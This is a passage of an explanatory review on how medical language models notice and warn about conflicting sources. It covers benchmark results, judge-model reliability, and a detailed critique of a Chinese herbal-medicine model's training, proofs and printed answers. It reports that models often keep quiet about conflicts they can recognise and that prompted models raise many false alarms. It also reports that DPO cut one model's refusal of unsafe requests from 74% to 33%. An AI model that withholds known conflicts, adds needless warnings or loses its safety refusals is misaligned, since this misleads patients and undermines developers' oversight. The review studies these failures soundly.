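Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on the type of conflict. To test models, they ran 458 questions through Google Search and kept about nine results for each. Two annotators independently labelled the type of conflict and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The team defined the answer a person would normally give for each type, and a language model checked whether the models' answers fitted that definition. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that included the correct type of conflict.

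| What the search results contain | Example | Expected answer | Questions | Passed, ordinary prompt | Passed, told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer with no added doubt | 161 | 78% | 90% |
| Different but compatible answers | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | One combined answer, not framed as a debate | 115 | 83% | 95% |
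| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the debate | 115 | 36% | 88% |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | The latest figure; older ones are optional | 62 | 74%, with misinformation | 80%, with misinformation |
| Misinformation | When did a television season come out? | The reliable answer, without the false one | 5 | see above | see above |

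The model did worst on real disputes. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of its failed answers. Those on disputed questions gave only one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one. Those on questions with no conflict, or with merely outdated sources, often hedged.

A working system would have to identify the type of conflict itself, and the five models that Cattan and colleagues tested did so correctly only 53% to 65% of the time. Even so, asking Gemini to name the type before answering raised its pass rate on disputed questions from 36% to 73%. On questions where the sources agreed, its pass rate fell slightly, from 78% to 75%.

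How the model should answer therefore depends on the type of conflict. The two trials of blood sugar control in intensive care could count as conflicting research, in which case the model should summarise both sides neutrally. They could also count as outdated and current evidence, in which case it should lead with the later result, which is what a nurse setting an insulin drip needs.

### Does even presentation create false balance?

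False balance means presenting two positions as equally credible when one has much weaker evidence. In 1998, a small study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Large studies in several countries then found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. An answer that gave each side one neutral paragraph could leave a parent believing that experts are divided, even if every sentence were accurate.

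Cattan and colleagues' rules give some protection against this. A model should disregard sources that are probably false, and its neutral summary should cover only authoritative viewpoints. But once a question counts as a real dispute, they treat a strong lean towards one side as an error, even though the evidence in a real dispute can be lopsided. Their test also provides little evidence of how models handle bad sources, because only five of its questions involve misinformation.

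The problem is harder when the weaker position comes from a whole medical system. Suppose a patient with bacterial pneumonia asks how to treat a fever and cough, and the model gives equal space to cooling herbs and antibiotics. The patient could reasonably conclude that either will work and delay taking antibiotics that might save their life.

Supporters of warnings can reply that this objection applies to giving both positions equal weight, not to mentioning the dispute. A warning can include both positions and the evidence for each, such as large trials for one and a retracted paper or traditional use for the other. Leaving out the weaker position also has a drawback, because a parent who has already heard that vaccines cause autism learns nothing about that claim from an answer that ignores it.

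This reply works when someone can compare the evidence, but the comparison may itself be biased. A model trained mostly on American guidelines may rate a French one as weaker simply because the French one appeared less often in its training data. A lack of trials doesn't show that a treatment fails. When Zhang Zhongjing's warming formulas and Wu Jutong's cooling ones both lack good trials for a patient's illness, the model has no basis for preferring one on trial evidence, and its answer should make that clear. When two committees read the same reviews but weigh benefit against harm differently, as with mammograms, the model can fairly stay neutral between their value judgments while still being frank about the evidence.

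### Four things to score

A conflict warning can go wrong at four points. The examples in the table are invented, but they use the mammogram guidelines described earlier.

| What to score | Question for the grader | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | Does the model recognise the conflict when someone asks about it directly? | It says that the task force and the physicians' college agree. |
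| Telling the user | Does an ordinary answer mention the conflict without prompting? | It advises a scan every two years and never mentions the college. |
| Describing it correctly | Are the organisations, positions and reasons right? | It says that the college opposes all screening before 50. |
| Giving sound advice | Does the advice fit the evidence and the patient? | It explains the dispute well, then tells a woman with a BRCA mutation that she can wait. |

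A single overall score can hide any of these failures, as it could with the meal plans that Göz and colleagues graded.

He and colleagues measured the difference between noticing and telling, although not in medicine. They took 100 requests for things such as emails, stories and plans, and added demands that contradicted earlier ones. One request, for instance, asked for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, the best models were usually right. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 87.3%. (F1 is high only when a model catches most of the conflicts and most of its alarms are correct.)

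The models behaved differently when they simply received the request. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the six models tested, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases: in 36% it asked what the user wanted, and in 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so. Qwen2.5-32B could identify almost every request with more than two conflicts when asked, but it seldom mentioned the conflicts in its answers.

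These models are older than today's best, and a contradiction inside one request differs from a conflict between two guidelines. But the results show that a model can pass a recognition test and still not tell the user about the contradiction. A test of medical models therefore needs to include ordinary questions that don't hint at a conflict.

### Why false alarms need matched questions

He and colleagues found that a prompt could make models flag conflicts. They told four models to check each request for conflicts and ask the user about any they found. The researchers also ran the same 100 requests without the contradictory demand, to see how often the models objected when nothing was wrong.

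| Model | Conflicts mentioned, no special prompt | Conflicts mentioned, with the prompt | False alarms, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 84% | 22% |

None of the four raised a false alarm without the prompt. Testing only the contradictory requests would have missed the false alarms raised with it, making the prompt look like a great success.

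False alarms matter even more in practice, because most questions probably involve no conflict. Suppose 5% of medical questions involve one, and a model warns about 80% of those but raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, 50 involve a conflict, and the model warns about 40 of them. The other 950 produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30%, are correct.

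In general, if *p* is the share of questions with a conflict, *s* the share of conflicts caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are right = *p*·*s* / (*p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

In this example, catching every conflict would raise the share of warnings that are correct only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would raise it to 68%. If conflicts were as rare in the requests that He and colleagues used as they are here, the prompted models' warnings would be correct only 9% to 17% of the time. Readers who keep seeing mistaken warnings may start to ignore the correct ones.

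The same formula shows why a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of question can mislead. On such a set, if a model catches 80% of conflicts and has a 10% false-alarm rate, its warnings would be right 89% of the time. The 5% figure is only an assumption. The real share isn't known from the large test collections, because Cattan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts. A developer would have to measure the share among the questions users actually ask.

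The questions without a conflict also need to match those with one in topic, length and number of documents. Otherwise a model could learn to warn whenever the word "mammogram" appears and still have a low false-alarm rate on easy questions about other topics. The emergency contraception guidelines provide a good pair of questions, because they conflict for a woman who vomits two and a half hours after taking the pill but agree for one who vomits after an hour. A model that applies the guidelines correctly should warn in the first case and answer directly in the second, even though the documents are identical.

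### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, covers advice more broadly. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 scoring criteria, according to *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' documentation for a public version of the test. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians, who wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Each criterion adds points for something the answer should include or subtracts points for something it should avoid. A judge model checks each criterion separately, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum possible.

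The documentation illustrates this with a woman who is nervous about starting insulin. An answer can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for covering safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her care team about the dose. An answer loses 8 points if it invents clinical information. One that did all four things but also invented clinical information would score 14 out of 22, or 64%.

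One of HealthBench's seven themes, responding under uncertainty, has 1,071 conversations and covers ambiguous symptoms and medical knowledge that is still changing. Another 594 conversations test whether the model asks for missing information. No theme is specifically about conflicting sources. A physician could write a criterion that rewards an answer for saying that guidelines differ, but the theme score would combine that criterion with many others.

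OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which tests tasks that clinicians bring to a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that it came out alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores out of 100, adjusted for answer length, for all four versions of HealthBench.

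| Version | What it contains | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' tasks | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | All 5,000 conversations | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 difficult conversations | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | Criteria on which physicians strongly agreed | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling, beyond which differences between strong models mostly reflect scoring errors. It recommends the Professional version for tracking further progress. The system card doesn't score uncertainty separately, so these numbers don't measure how often GPT-6 Astra tells users about a conflict.

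Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. For every 500 characters beyond 2,000, an answer loses 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on the Professional version, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. An 800-character warning, about the length of the mammogram example in the first section, would lose almost 5 points on HealthBench, so it would lower the score unless it met criteria worth more than that. The adjustment discourages padding, but it also penalises a useful warning if the physicians who wrote the criteria didn't think of the conflict.

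An average can also hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that worst-case scores on HealthBench were a third lower and that models were still unreliable at asking for context. Those results come from earlier models, but the concern is still relevant to warnings because a patient usually sees only one answer and can't know whether another attempt would have mentioned the conflict.

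### Can a language model grade the answers?

All these tests use language models as judges, because having people read so many answers would cost too much. The judges usually agree with people. Cattan and colleagues checked their judge against human judgements on 100 examples and found it was right 89% of the time. Another team, He and colleagues, labelled 400 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 98% of them. This second judge had an easier task, since it only had to decide whether a response mentioned a conflict and what the tested model did next.

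High overall agreement can hide large errors on the answers that matter most. Zhang and colleagues had two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, score behaviour in 400 answers of all kinds, and the judges agreed on 88%. But on the 144 answers to substantive conflicts, DeepSeek passed 10% and Gemini passed 19%. A judge that failed all 144 without reading them would have agreed with DeepSeek on 90%. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. Kappa was 0.75 across all 400 answers, which is good, but the judges may still be unreliable on substantive conflicts.

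Scores can also change when a different team runs the test. Inspect Evals reran HealthBench Hard on 250 conversations with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, compared with 2% in OpenAI's original paper, and o1 scored 18%, compared with 8%. The choice of conversations, the scoring code or the judge could explain the difference, although the maintainers compared three possible judges with physicians' verdicts and found no significant difference among the judges. HealthBench scores from different teams are therefore hard to compare, even when the model and the test have the same names.

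Judging whether a warning describes a conflict correctly is harder still, because the judge may lack the same knowledge as the model. A judge that knows only the American advice on brain scans could mark a correct account of the French advice as an error. A written reference, like the checklists Göz and colleagues used, would help. It should give each organisation's position, its date and its reasons, and a clinician who knows the field should check it.

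## How was a Chinese herbal medicine model trained to warn about conflicts?

In September 2025, researchers from Capital Normal University in Beijing and the University of Queensland described ZhiFangDanTai, a language model that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends a Chinese herbal formula. They wrote some of its instruction data to teach it to notice when sources conflict and warn the user. But they tested only how well the model recommends and explains formulas, so their results don't show whether it learned to warn. In one answer they printed, the model does something that their conflict data describes as a mistake.

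### Six kinds of conflict

The team sorted conflicts into three categories with two subclasses each.

| Category | Subclass | The team's example |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in medical theories | TCM and Western medicine | For a cold, TCM uses warming herbs such as ephedra to restore the body's balance. Western medicine blames a virus and treats the symptoms, for instance with drugs that lower fever. |
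| Differences in medical theories | Differences within TCM | For a fever, an old-style doctor might choose cinnamon twig and a modern one forsythia. Some patients want the ancient remedy when the doctor prefers a newer one. |
| Conflicting information sources | Old books and new science | Old books called cinnabar safe. Research has since shown that long-term use can be toxic. |
| Conflicting information sources | Regional differences | Doctors in south China often use cooling herbs for "damp-heat", while doctors in the north prefer warming herbs for cold conditions. |
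| Practical problems | Personal needs and general advice | A program might suggest ginseng for energy without recognising that it could harm someone with "yin deficiency". |
| Practical problems | Law and medical practice | China allows processed aconite, a poisonous plant. Western countries ban it. |

These examples call for different answers. Cinnabar is a mineral that contains mercury, so a model should lead with the modern finding and mention the old view only as history. For aconite, the model needs the user's location, as the team points out. The regional example is at most an apparent conflict, because the southern doctors are treating damp-heat and the northern doctors are treating cold. The ginseng example hardly involves a conflict between sources, because TCM texts themselves include warnings against giving warming herbs such as ginseng to patients with yin deficiency, a TCM diagnosis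 in which the body lacks its cooling, moistening element.

The descriptions explain each disagreement but not how the model should respond to it, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends on that response. The paper includes no example request and response from the conflict data, so readers can't tell whether the warnings should name both sides and give reasons or just add a sentence of caution. It also doesn't report how many conflict examples there were, who wrote them or whether a TCM doctor checked them.

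### From formula records to an answer

ZhiFangDanTai combines retrieval with two rounds of further training. The team first turned 80,000 formula records into a knowledge graph with seven groups of information: diseases, recommended formulas, herbs and their roles, suitable patients, tongue and pulse signs, contraindications, and preparation methods. For "intestinal wind bleeding", a traditional Chinese medicine diagnosis for bloody stools, the graph includes a pill named after the condition, its main ingredient (dried persimmon cake) and advice to avoid it in pregnancy.

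When a user describes symptoms *x*, the system first writes an expanded description *x*′. An encoder, which does the same job as MAM-AI's search model, then helps the system find a relevant entry *A*ᵢ in each of the seven groups. The probability of choosing an entry rises with its similarity to the two descriptions:

*p*(*A*ᵢ) ∝ exp(*E*(*A*ᵢ)·*E*(*x* ‖ *x*′)),

where *E* is the encoder and ‖ joins the two texts. A language model condenses the seven entries into one summary, *c*. This method is called GraphRAG, because it is retrieval-augmented generation that searches a graph. A conflict can disappear when the model writes the summary. If two entries disagree and the summary keeps only one, the model that writes the final answer never receives the other.

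For SFT, the team randomly chose 60,000 items. Each has the same instruction (recommend a formula and explain it), the symptoms with the retrieved summary, and a reference answer *y* that came from human annotators and a language model. The training loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

*L*(SFT) = −E[log *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*)].

Here *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer given the symptoms and summary, and E is the average over all items. The loss falls as that probability rises. The team doesn't say whether the 60,000 items include the conflict examples, so it isn't clear whether this step taught the model to give warnings.

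The second round used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The fine-tuned model wrote 3,000 pairs of answers, and the team scored both answers in each pair for quality. Call the higher-scoring answer *y*⁺ and the other *y*⁻. For any answer, let *R* be its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the frozen copy. The loss is then

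*L*(DPO) = −E[log σ(*β*·log *R*(*y*⁺) − *β*·log *R*(*y*⁻))],

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the two probabilities. (The team's printed loss has *β* only on the first term, but a later equation has it on both.) At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With *β* at 0.2, the value that worked best for the team, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.56. The loss also falls to 0.56 if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because only the ratio between them counts.

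DPO's effect on warnings depends on how the team scored the pairs, which they don't explain. If the scorers preferred a neat, complete formula, DPO could have taught the model to leave warnings out. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) documented a similar step more fully in *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment*. To train a model that grades prescriptions, they used 10,000 samples with six candidate prescriptions each. TCM experts rated how well each candidate suited the diagnosis and marked incompatible herbs, unsafe materials and risks in pregnancy.

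It's also unclear which model the team trained. They call it LLaMA3.2-7B in one place and Llama3-Chinese-Chat in another, and Meta never released a Llama 3.2 of that size.

### What the tests measured

The team tested ZhiFangDanTai on 5,000 items from the formula records and 7,600 patient records from Haodf.com, a Chinese website where people consult doctors. TCM experts supplied the correct formulas for the patient records. The model had no extra training on these records.

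Eight metrics make up the overall score. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer. The team designed or adapted the other six for TCM:

| Metric | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Compatibility compliance | Whether the formula breaks traditional rules against combining certain herbs |
| Herb roles | Whether each herb has the correct role in the formula |
| Counter-hallucination rate | Whether the answer as a whole is factually accurate |
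| FactScore | The share of individual factual statements that evidence supports |
| Structure and clarity | Whether the answer is clear and has six expected parts, including ingredients, tongue and pulse signs, and contraindications |
| Logic | The share of sentences that fit together logically |

None of the eight metrics measures whether the model noticed a conflict between sources or told the user about it. The closest is the credit for contraindications, but a warning such as "avoid in pregnancy" can be correct and useful even when no sources disagree. A warning could even lower the BLEU score if the reference answer had none, because the extra words wouldn't match. Each patient record includes a correct formula, but no label showing whether TCM doctors would disagree with each other about the case, or whether TCM and biomedicine would disagree.

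The next table gives the average of the eight metrics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Formula records | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, with no retrieval or further training | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek, with no retrieval or further training | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama with GraphRAG | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama with GraphRAG and SFT | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ZhiFangDanTai (GraphRAG, SFT and DPO) | 0.84 | 0.82 |

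(The team printed 0.55 as DeepSeek's average on the formula records, but its eight scores average 0.69.)

Further training made the answers more like the reference answers. On the formula records, about two-thirds of ZhiFangDanTai's lead over the untrained Llama comes from the word-overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE. Some of that lead probably reflects the format of the answers, because ZhiFangDanTai was trained on 60,000 items in that format and the untrained Llama was not. The test items may also have been too easy for any system that used the graph. The team built the graph from the same collection that supplied the test items and doesn't report removing those items first, so a search could have returned the record containing the correct answer. The patient records came from elsewhere, so they are better evidence that the model can recommend formulas.

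In further comparisons, the team varied the number of retrieved results, the base model and the detail of the graph, and tried an extra round of general training on TCM texts. The extra training seemed to make the model worse, but the difference may partly reflect the choice of base model. In that comparison, all of ZhiFangDanTai's scores are identical to those another table gives for a version built on Qwen, a different base model.

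The team did not compare ZhiFangDanTai with a version trained without the conflict data, so a good warning could have come from the base model's stored knowledge or from a retrieved document. To measure what the conflict data contributed, they would have needed to ask both versions the same questions, including some about conflicts held out of training.

Tests of TCM safety already existed when the team published. *MTCMB* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, June 2025) includes 100 questions on toxic herbs, pregnancy and acupuncture, half fill-in-the-blank and half multiple choice. GPT-4.1 scored 71% on the fill-in-the-blank questions and 74% on the multiple-choice ones, while the Gemini model tested scored 82% and 86%. In December 2025, Li and colleagues released a 600-question test that comes closer to testing for source conflicts. Its 100 medical ethics questions cover topics including conflicts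 between traditional concepts and modern medicine. They are multiple choice, so they test whether a model notices a conflict but not whether it tells the user. The test's 300 clinical cases require written answers, and the scoring covers herb safety and precautions.

### Why the proofs don't cover warnings

The team also presents four mathematical propositions as proof that its training reduces errors and hallucinations (made-up content). Even if all four were correct, they wouldn't show that the model warns about conflicts. The "error" in the first two propositions is low when the model gives a high probability to the reference answer. If the reference answer recommends one formula and ignores a dispute, a model with a lower error will ignore the dispute more reliably.

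The first proposition is that adding GraphRAG to SFT lowers the error by at least *γ*/*β*. *γ* is the least information that the summary *c* adds about the correct answer once the model has the symptoms. *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and is unrelated to the *β* in DPO. The basic idea is sound, since a relevant summary makes the correct answer easier to predict. But to guarantee the reduction, the team assumes, without deriving it, that the squared slope of the loss is always at least as large as the squared information. This can't hold throughout training, because training settles where the slope is close to zero, while the summary remains as informative as it was at the start.

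The next part of the derivation also has a gap. The team calculates a reduction of at least *γ*²/2*β* per training step, then states that the total after *T* steps is *γ*/*β*. Adding up the steps gives at least *Tγ*²/2*β*, which equals *γ*/*β* only if *T* is 2/*γ*.

According to the second proposition, DPO lowers the error further, by the average of Δ/*β*. Δ measures how much more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one under the frozen model. The proof assumes that DPO makes the preferred answer more likely, but the loss only requires the gap between the two answers to widen. In practice, the preferred answer often becomes less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a prompt. On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while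 "Yes" became more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers also lose probability on data the model hasn't trained on.

This could matter for warnings as well as for the proof. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74% to 33%. They traced the drop to pairs of responses that the model represents similarly. The model may also represent an answer with a warning much like the same answer without one, so a developer who trains on such pairs should check that warnings become more common.

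The second proof also contains an error in its final average. The team assumes that half of the answers are preferred and half rejected. Their inequalities subtract Δ/*β* from the error bound for a preferred answer and add Δ/*β* for a rejected one. The average change is therefore zero, but the team writes −Δ/*β*. Even if DPO did raise the probability of every preferred answer, the proof would show no improvement.

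The third proposition limits the probability of a hallucination to at most *ε* + *δ*. In effect, *ε* is the chance that retrieval misses a relevant fact, and *δ* is the chance that the model departs from what it retrieved. This limit is reasonable if the retrieved text is correct. But a model that copies an old book on cinnabar has not departed from its source, and the limit does not require it to mention newer research.

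The last proposition is that DPO makes hallucinated answers exponentially less likely. It treats every rejected answer as a hallucination, although a rejected answer is only the one with the lower score. It also assumes that the preferred answer's probability stays about the same, while the second proposition needs it to rise. A further problem concerns the formula for the best possible model under DPO, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

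*π*\*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*Z*(*x*))·*π*_ref(*y* | *x*)·exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*).

In this formula, *π*_ref is the frozen model, *r* is the reward for an answer, and *Z* rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The team's argument that *Z* equals 1 is circular, because it leaves *Z* out when defining the reward and then substitutes that reward back into the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how a model trained with DPO behaves on unfamiliar kinds of input, and these proofs don't settle that question.

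### What the model told two patients

The team printed several systems' answers to two cases, and these answers are the only direct evidence of how ZhiFangDanTai handles risk. The first case, taken from the patient records, describes a patient who has had a tired back, palpitations and shortness of breath for ten months. The symptoms come and go, both at emotional moments and at rest. The patient has exercised throughout life and has no history of high blood pressure or diabetes.

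Heart disease could cause these symptoms. DeepSeek's answer included herbs but also advised an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a heart ultrasound to rule it out, and urgent care for chest pain or fainting. The version of the team's system with GraphRAG and SFT, but without DPO, also advised an ECG. ZhiFangDanTai's answer didn't mention heart tests. It gave a diagnosis of "heart yin deficiency with internal heat", recommended 11 herbs, and ended with a note that the prescription was for reference only and needed professional supervision. Its answer to the other case ended with the same note, a generic disclaimer that the team added to make clear that the system doesn't replace a doctor's judgement. The note doesn't mention that a biomedical doctor would want to check the heart first.

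The first herb on ZhiFangDanTai's list is ginseng, at 10 grams. The team's conflict data describes giving ginseng to a person with yin deficiency as a mistake, yet the answer doesn't include a warning about it. A TCM practitioner could partly defend the choice because the recipe resembles Tianwang Buxin Dan, a traditional remedy for palpitations that contains ginseng. But the traditional version balances the ginseng with a much larger amount of rehmannia, a cooling herb that ZhiFangDanTai's recipe lacks.

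The answer from the version without DPO suggested coating the pills with cinnabar, as the traditional recipe does. This repeated an old book's advice without the new science, which is another of the team's six subclasses. The answer mentioned that "modern substitutes" were available but not that cinnabar contains mercury. The final model's answer omitted both the coating and the earlier answer's advice to have an ECG. DPO may have caused both changes, but one answer from each model isn't enough to establish that.

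The second case comes closest to a conflict warning. The patient has a bloated chest, a low fever, little appetite and progressive weight loss. ZhiFangDanTai recommended a pill containing rhinoceros horn and added that modern practice requires an ethical substitute. China banned trade in rhinoceros horn in 1993, so law and medical practice conflict here, but the answer doesn't mention the ban or name a substitute. Training on the conflict data may not explain the note, because Llama with GraphRAG gave a similar one without further training. ZhiFangDanTai also didn't suggest looking for a disease that could explain the weight loss, while DeepSeek advised checking for stomach and thyroid problems.

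The team's comments on these answers raise doubts about how carefully they judged accuracy. They criticised the GraphRAG answer for including rhinoceros horn, ophiopogon and sophora root, then described ZhiFangDanTai's recipe, which contains the same three ingredients, as "fully compliant". They said DeepSeek had invented Wenxin granules, which are a real Chinese medicine for irregular heartbeat. They did not criticise the cinnabar coating, and listed only strengths for the answer that left out the heart tests.

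## How can training examples about conflicts be built?

The ZhiFangDanTai team published none of its conflict examples, so other developers can't check or reuse them. Work by other teams suggests six steps: find conflicts, label their type, write the response the model should learn, add similar questions without a conflict, have clinicians review the records, and set some conflicts aside for testing. Researchers have tried each step, mostly for other purposes, but the full sequence is still a proposal when applied to medical conflict warnings.

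### Finding conflicts in guidelines and research

The most direct way to find conflicts is to compare guidelines. Ren found conflicting pairs by chance, but Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, searched for them systematically in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that lower blood sugar and can also protect the heart and kidneys. They used a language model to turn each drug recommendation into a rule with a condition (which patients it covers) and an action (such as "recommend" or "contraindicate"). They then used a logic solver, which checks whether several statements can be true together, to search for two rules with opposing actions that could apply to the same patient.

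| Overlap between the two conditions | Name | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules cover exactly the same patients (*C*₁ ⇔ *C*₂) | Intrinsic conflict | 37 |
| One rule covers a subgroup of the other's patients (*C*₁ ⊂ *C*₂) | Implication conflict | 115 |
| The rules share only some patients (*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ≠ ∅) | Local conflict | 2,442 |

A local conflict can arise when one rule favours the drug for chronic kidney disease and another opposes it for low blood pressure, because a patient can have both conditions. The solver counts every logically possible patient, however rare, so a developer would still have to pick out the combinations that clinicians see.

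Turning sentences into rules is the weak point. An expert checked 565 rules and found that 80.1% matched the original text exactly. In more than half of the faulty rules, the model left out a condition that the guideline only implied. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for everyone, which would conflict with advice for people without diabetes. Xie and Du corrected these errors before counting the conflicts.

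A solver can also miss a conflict that a guideline only implies. In the labour guidelines, WHO's newer manual starts the active phase at 5 cm, which implies that a midwife should not start the chart at 4 cm. If the rule leaves out that implication, the solver has two instructions to start a chart and finds no conflict between them.

Xie and Du also built a test of 226 pairs, including 97 conflicts and 60 pairs with no relation. Without human correction, their system had an F1 score of 0.86 on conflicts, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5. The comparison favours their system because the experts who labelled the pairs started from its output.

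Searching the research literature, as Zhang and colleagues did, produces more candidate conflicts but less certain ones. Conflicts are even harder to find in general health advice. Gatto, Basak and Preum (2022), in *Scope of Pre-trained Language Models for Detecting Conflicting Health Information*, collected 47,600 candidate statements from four health websites. Annotators read 5,393 of them and found that 2,715 gave health advice. But when the team paired statements that took opposite positions on the same topic, they found very few useful conflicts, because the advice was spread across so many topics.

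### Conflicts written by crowd workers

Gatto and colleagues already had 2,006 annotated pairs of real advice from an earlier project. To get more, they hired 88 crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers received a real statement and wrote another that conflicted with it in a specified way. Given "Drink less alcohol", for example, a worker might write "Drink less alcohol if you suffer from heart disease". The team checked the workers' statements and kept 1,897 of them.

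The crowd-written conflicts were unrealistic. Workers often changed only a few words, repeated the same patterns and wrote medically incorrect advice. The team had asked them only to imitate the language of a conflict. The next table shows how this affected the F1 scores of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that the team trained to recognise four types of conflict.

| Type of conflict | Trained on real pairs, tested on real | Trained on crowd pairs, tested on real | Trained on both, tested on real | Trained on both, tested on crowd pairs |
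|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: one statement favours what the other opposes | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Sub-typical: they differ over a variety, such as full-fat milk | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Conditional: they conflict only for some people | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Temporal: they differ over when to act | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Adding the crowd-written pairs to the real ones helped with every type of conflict, although the gain on temporal conflicts was tiny. The crowd-written pairs were a poor substitute for real ones on three of the four types, and they made the test far too easy. A developer can therefore use invented conflicts as extra training data but should test only on real ones.

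Even some of the real pairs would be unsuitable for teaching warnings. For example, one pair that the dataset labels a direct conflict consists of advice to limit sweetened snacks and advice that fruit is a healthy snack. A person can follow both, so a model trained to warn about such pairs would learn to raise false alarms.

### Fixing the conflict before writing the question

Language models can write examples faster than crowd workers, but a model that writes freely may produce a conflict with no clear answer, or no conflict at all. In *FLOWEDIT*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having a language model plan the conflict before writing the problem. The model chose a quantity to dispute, listed its possible values and worked out how to calculate an answer from each. It then wrote the problem around that plan and solved each version separately. The resulting 5,000 problems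 cover mathematics and everyday situations, not medicine.

In the last stage, the model checked every solution for logic and consistency, while a separate program recalculated the arithmetic. People then checked a sample. The team sent faulty problems back for rewriting, because deleting them could have left too many easy ones.

Each problem has one to four valid answers. Problems with only one teach the model not to assume that every problem contains a conflict, and some of these are written to look as if they do. In one, someone adds 8 red marbles to a jar, then 4 more "making 12", then 3 more "making 15". The numbers 8, 12 and 15 are running totals, but a careless reader might take them for conflicting counts.

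Most of the improvement came from training on the examples. With a prompt alone, the small model Qwen2.5-3B gave the complete set of answers for 4% of problems. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the dataset raised this to 34%, and adding a training objective designed to keep the answers distinct raised it to 39%. The test problems came from the same generator as the training examples, so the model may have learned their format as well as the skill.

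A medical developer can't use the first stage unchanged, because an invented dose, unlike an invented number of marbles, could cause harm if it ended up in the trained model's advice. A safer version starts from two real passages that conflict and has the language model write only the patient's situation and the question.

| Way of finding conflicts | Main strength | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compare guidelines | Real recommendations with a known origin | A rule loses a condition and creates a conflict that isn't there |
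| Search the literature | Many candidates | The studies differ in dose, patients or method and don't really conflict |
| Generate cases | Any type, in any number | The conflict is medically false or follows a repeated pattern |

### Labelling the type of conflict

The target response depends on the label, so annotators need rules for borderline cases. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives such rules for a dataset of 5,781 items. Yang, Liu and colleagues assembled it from ten existing datasets, including the search results that Cattan and colleagues collected, and sorted the items into six types. The medical examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the dataset.

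| Type | What defines it | Medical illustration | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Each statement was true at its own time | An old and a current screening guideline | 960 |
| Misinformation | At least one statement is false | A claim that the measles vaccine causes autism | 1,004 |
| Inferential | The conflict appears only after reasoning, and one conclusion is right | Two lines of reasoning reach different diagnoses | 787 |
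| Perspective | The positions are incompatible | Two views on mammograms at 42 | 1,010 |
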